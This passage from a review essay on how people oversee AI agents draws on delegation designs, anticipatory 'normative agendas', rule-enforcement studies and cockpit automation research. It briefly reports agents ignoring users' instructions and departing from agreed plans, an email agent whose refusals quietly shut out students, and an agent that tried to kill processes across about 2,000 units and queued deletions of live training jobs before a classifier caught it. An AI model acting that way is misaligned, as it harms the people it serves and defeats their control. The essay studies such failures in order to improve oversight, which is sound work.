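- **Changes outside the work.** The user may change the goal, an outside service may fail, or a more urgent job may arrive.
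- **Problems with the performer.** It may fall behind, exceed its budget, fail a check or stop responding.

If part of a task fails and its effects can be undone, the system can automatically give that part to another performer. If the part is critical and its effects can't be undone, the system must stop or call a person. To keep a job from passing back and forth between two mediocre performers, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a waiting period or rising fees, much as Scallen and colleagues proposed a minimum time between handovers for pilots.

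This design answers the old complaint about static allocation more fully than Sheridan's model does, because it includes criteria for when work should move from one performer to another. But it is only a design, and the evidence for its parts comes from other work. Experiments on learning to defer, mostly with simulated experts, support matching cases to ability. Daily use of Friday, the meeting agent, showed that software can take a decision back from a person who doesn't answer. Anthropic's classifier tests automatic monitoring, but only for dangerous commands. None of this work tests the market of bids, credentials and contracts that the design relies on to find a suitable performer.

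The proposal also depends on verification, which is hardest where supervisors most need help. Programmers can test a booking page, but no test can settle whether a market report picked out the right findings. Splitting the report into parts may make each part easy to check without showing whether the findings were the right ones.

### Preparing beforehand and learning afterwards

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that approving each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing broad patterns afterwards can come too late to prevent harm. It therefore recommends that the supervisor put more effort into planning and teaching before the agent acts, and into learning afterwards.

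Their example is an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It has a reasonable ground for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a late request. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, a pattern the professor would never have accepted. The monitoring that Tomašev and colleagues describe could easily miss this pattern, because each step would pass its check.

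Baum and colleagues want the professor to write what they call a *normative agenda*. It states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back. The professor later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Under this proposal the professor watches the agent less, but still intervenes live when the conditions set in the agenda are met.

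A little evidence suggests that revising an agent's rules helps. In a study of *ZORO* (2026), a tool for enforcing users' rules on a coding agent, 12 people wrote rules, did one task, refined some of the rules and did another. The agent complied with 60 of 77 rules in the first task and 84 of 89 in the second. The study had no comparison group, so an easier second task could explain some of the improvement.

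A supervisor can prepare by writing good rules, but an agent may not follow them. In the Reddit reports, ignored instructions and departures from an agreed plan together made up 24.5% of the failures. Baum and colleagues recognise this problem and want technical limits on what the agent can do as well as written guidance. Developers in the discussions sampled by Park and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. Some used hooks, small programs that run automatically at a set point, for example to run a test after every edit. The hook runs the test even when the agent would have ignored a written request to do so.

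Participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), who could inspect a record of everything a coding agent had done, usually checked one part of it to answer a specific question. This is an efficient way to find out why a test failed, but it wouldn't reveal the neglected students unless the professor already suspected something, so the software would have to summarise refusals by type of correspondent. Somebody would have to choose those types in advance, which again requires foreseeing what might go wrong.

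Baum and colleagues discuss the risk that written agendas and regular inspections will create only an illusion of control. They would make supervisors answerable for harm that falls within their role, even when nobody could have foreseen it. Answerable here means owing an explanation, which may show that no blame is due. That seems fair to a professor who chose the agent and wrote its agenda, but much less fair to an employee whose company chose the agent, set its limits and allowed no time for inspection.

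### What carries over from cockpits and plants

The findings about attention apply best to people who direct AI agents, because those findings depend more on the person than on the machine. The out-of-the-loop problem also seems to apply. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that, among 59 computer science students, those who used coding agents were productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder to extend. Endsley and Kiris found the same link between handing over choices and losing track of the situation. Programmers can reread the code before they continue, though, so losing track of it usually just slows them down.

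Findings about people who must take over within seconds apply less well to people who direct AI agents. An aircraft keeps moving while its pilots think, but most programming can stop for an hour, and developers can usually restore an earlier version. The exceptions are actions that nobody can undo, which agents can take faster than a person can read them. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of its computing system and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Inagaki's argument for giving the computer authority just below V1 applies here, because a brief mistaken block does little harm, while a late block may be useless.

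Research on trained operators is the hardest to apply to people who direct AI agents, because anyone can direct an agent without a licence or simulator training. The student experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning object to may therefore be the better guide. In Anthropic's session data, people who seemed to be novices at a task had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time and the others 5% to 7%. Anthropic used its own models to rate both expertise and success from the transcripts, so a clearly worded request may have raised both ratings.

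Bainbridge's warning about fading skills needs some adjustment for people who direct AI agents. A pilot has to be able to land the aircraft if the automation fails, whereas a user whose agent fails can often try another agent or ask a colleague. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%, so being able to write the program by hand seems to matter less than understanding what it is for. An accountant who has never programmed can direct an agent to write a script that reconciles accounts, and can spot a month-end case that the script handles wrongly. To keep spotting such errors, the accountant needs to reconcile some accounts by hand, even if the script is faster.
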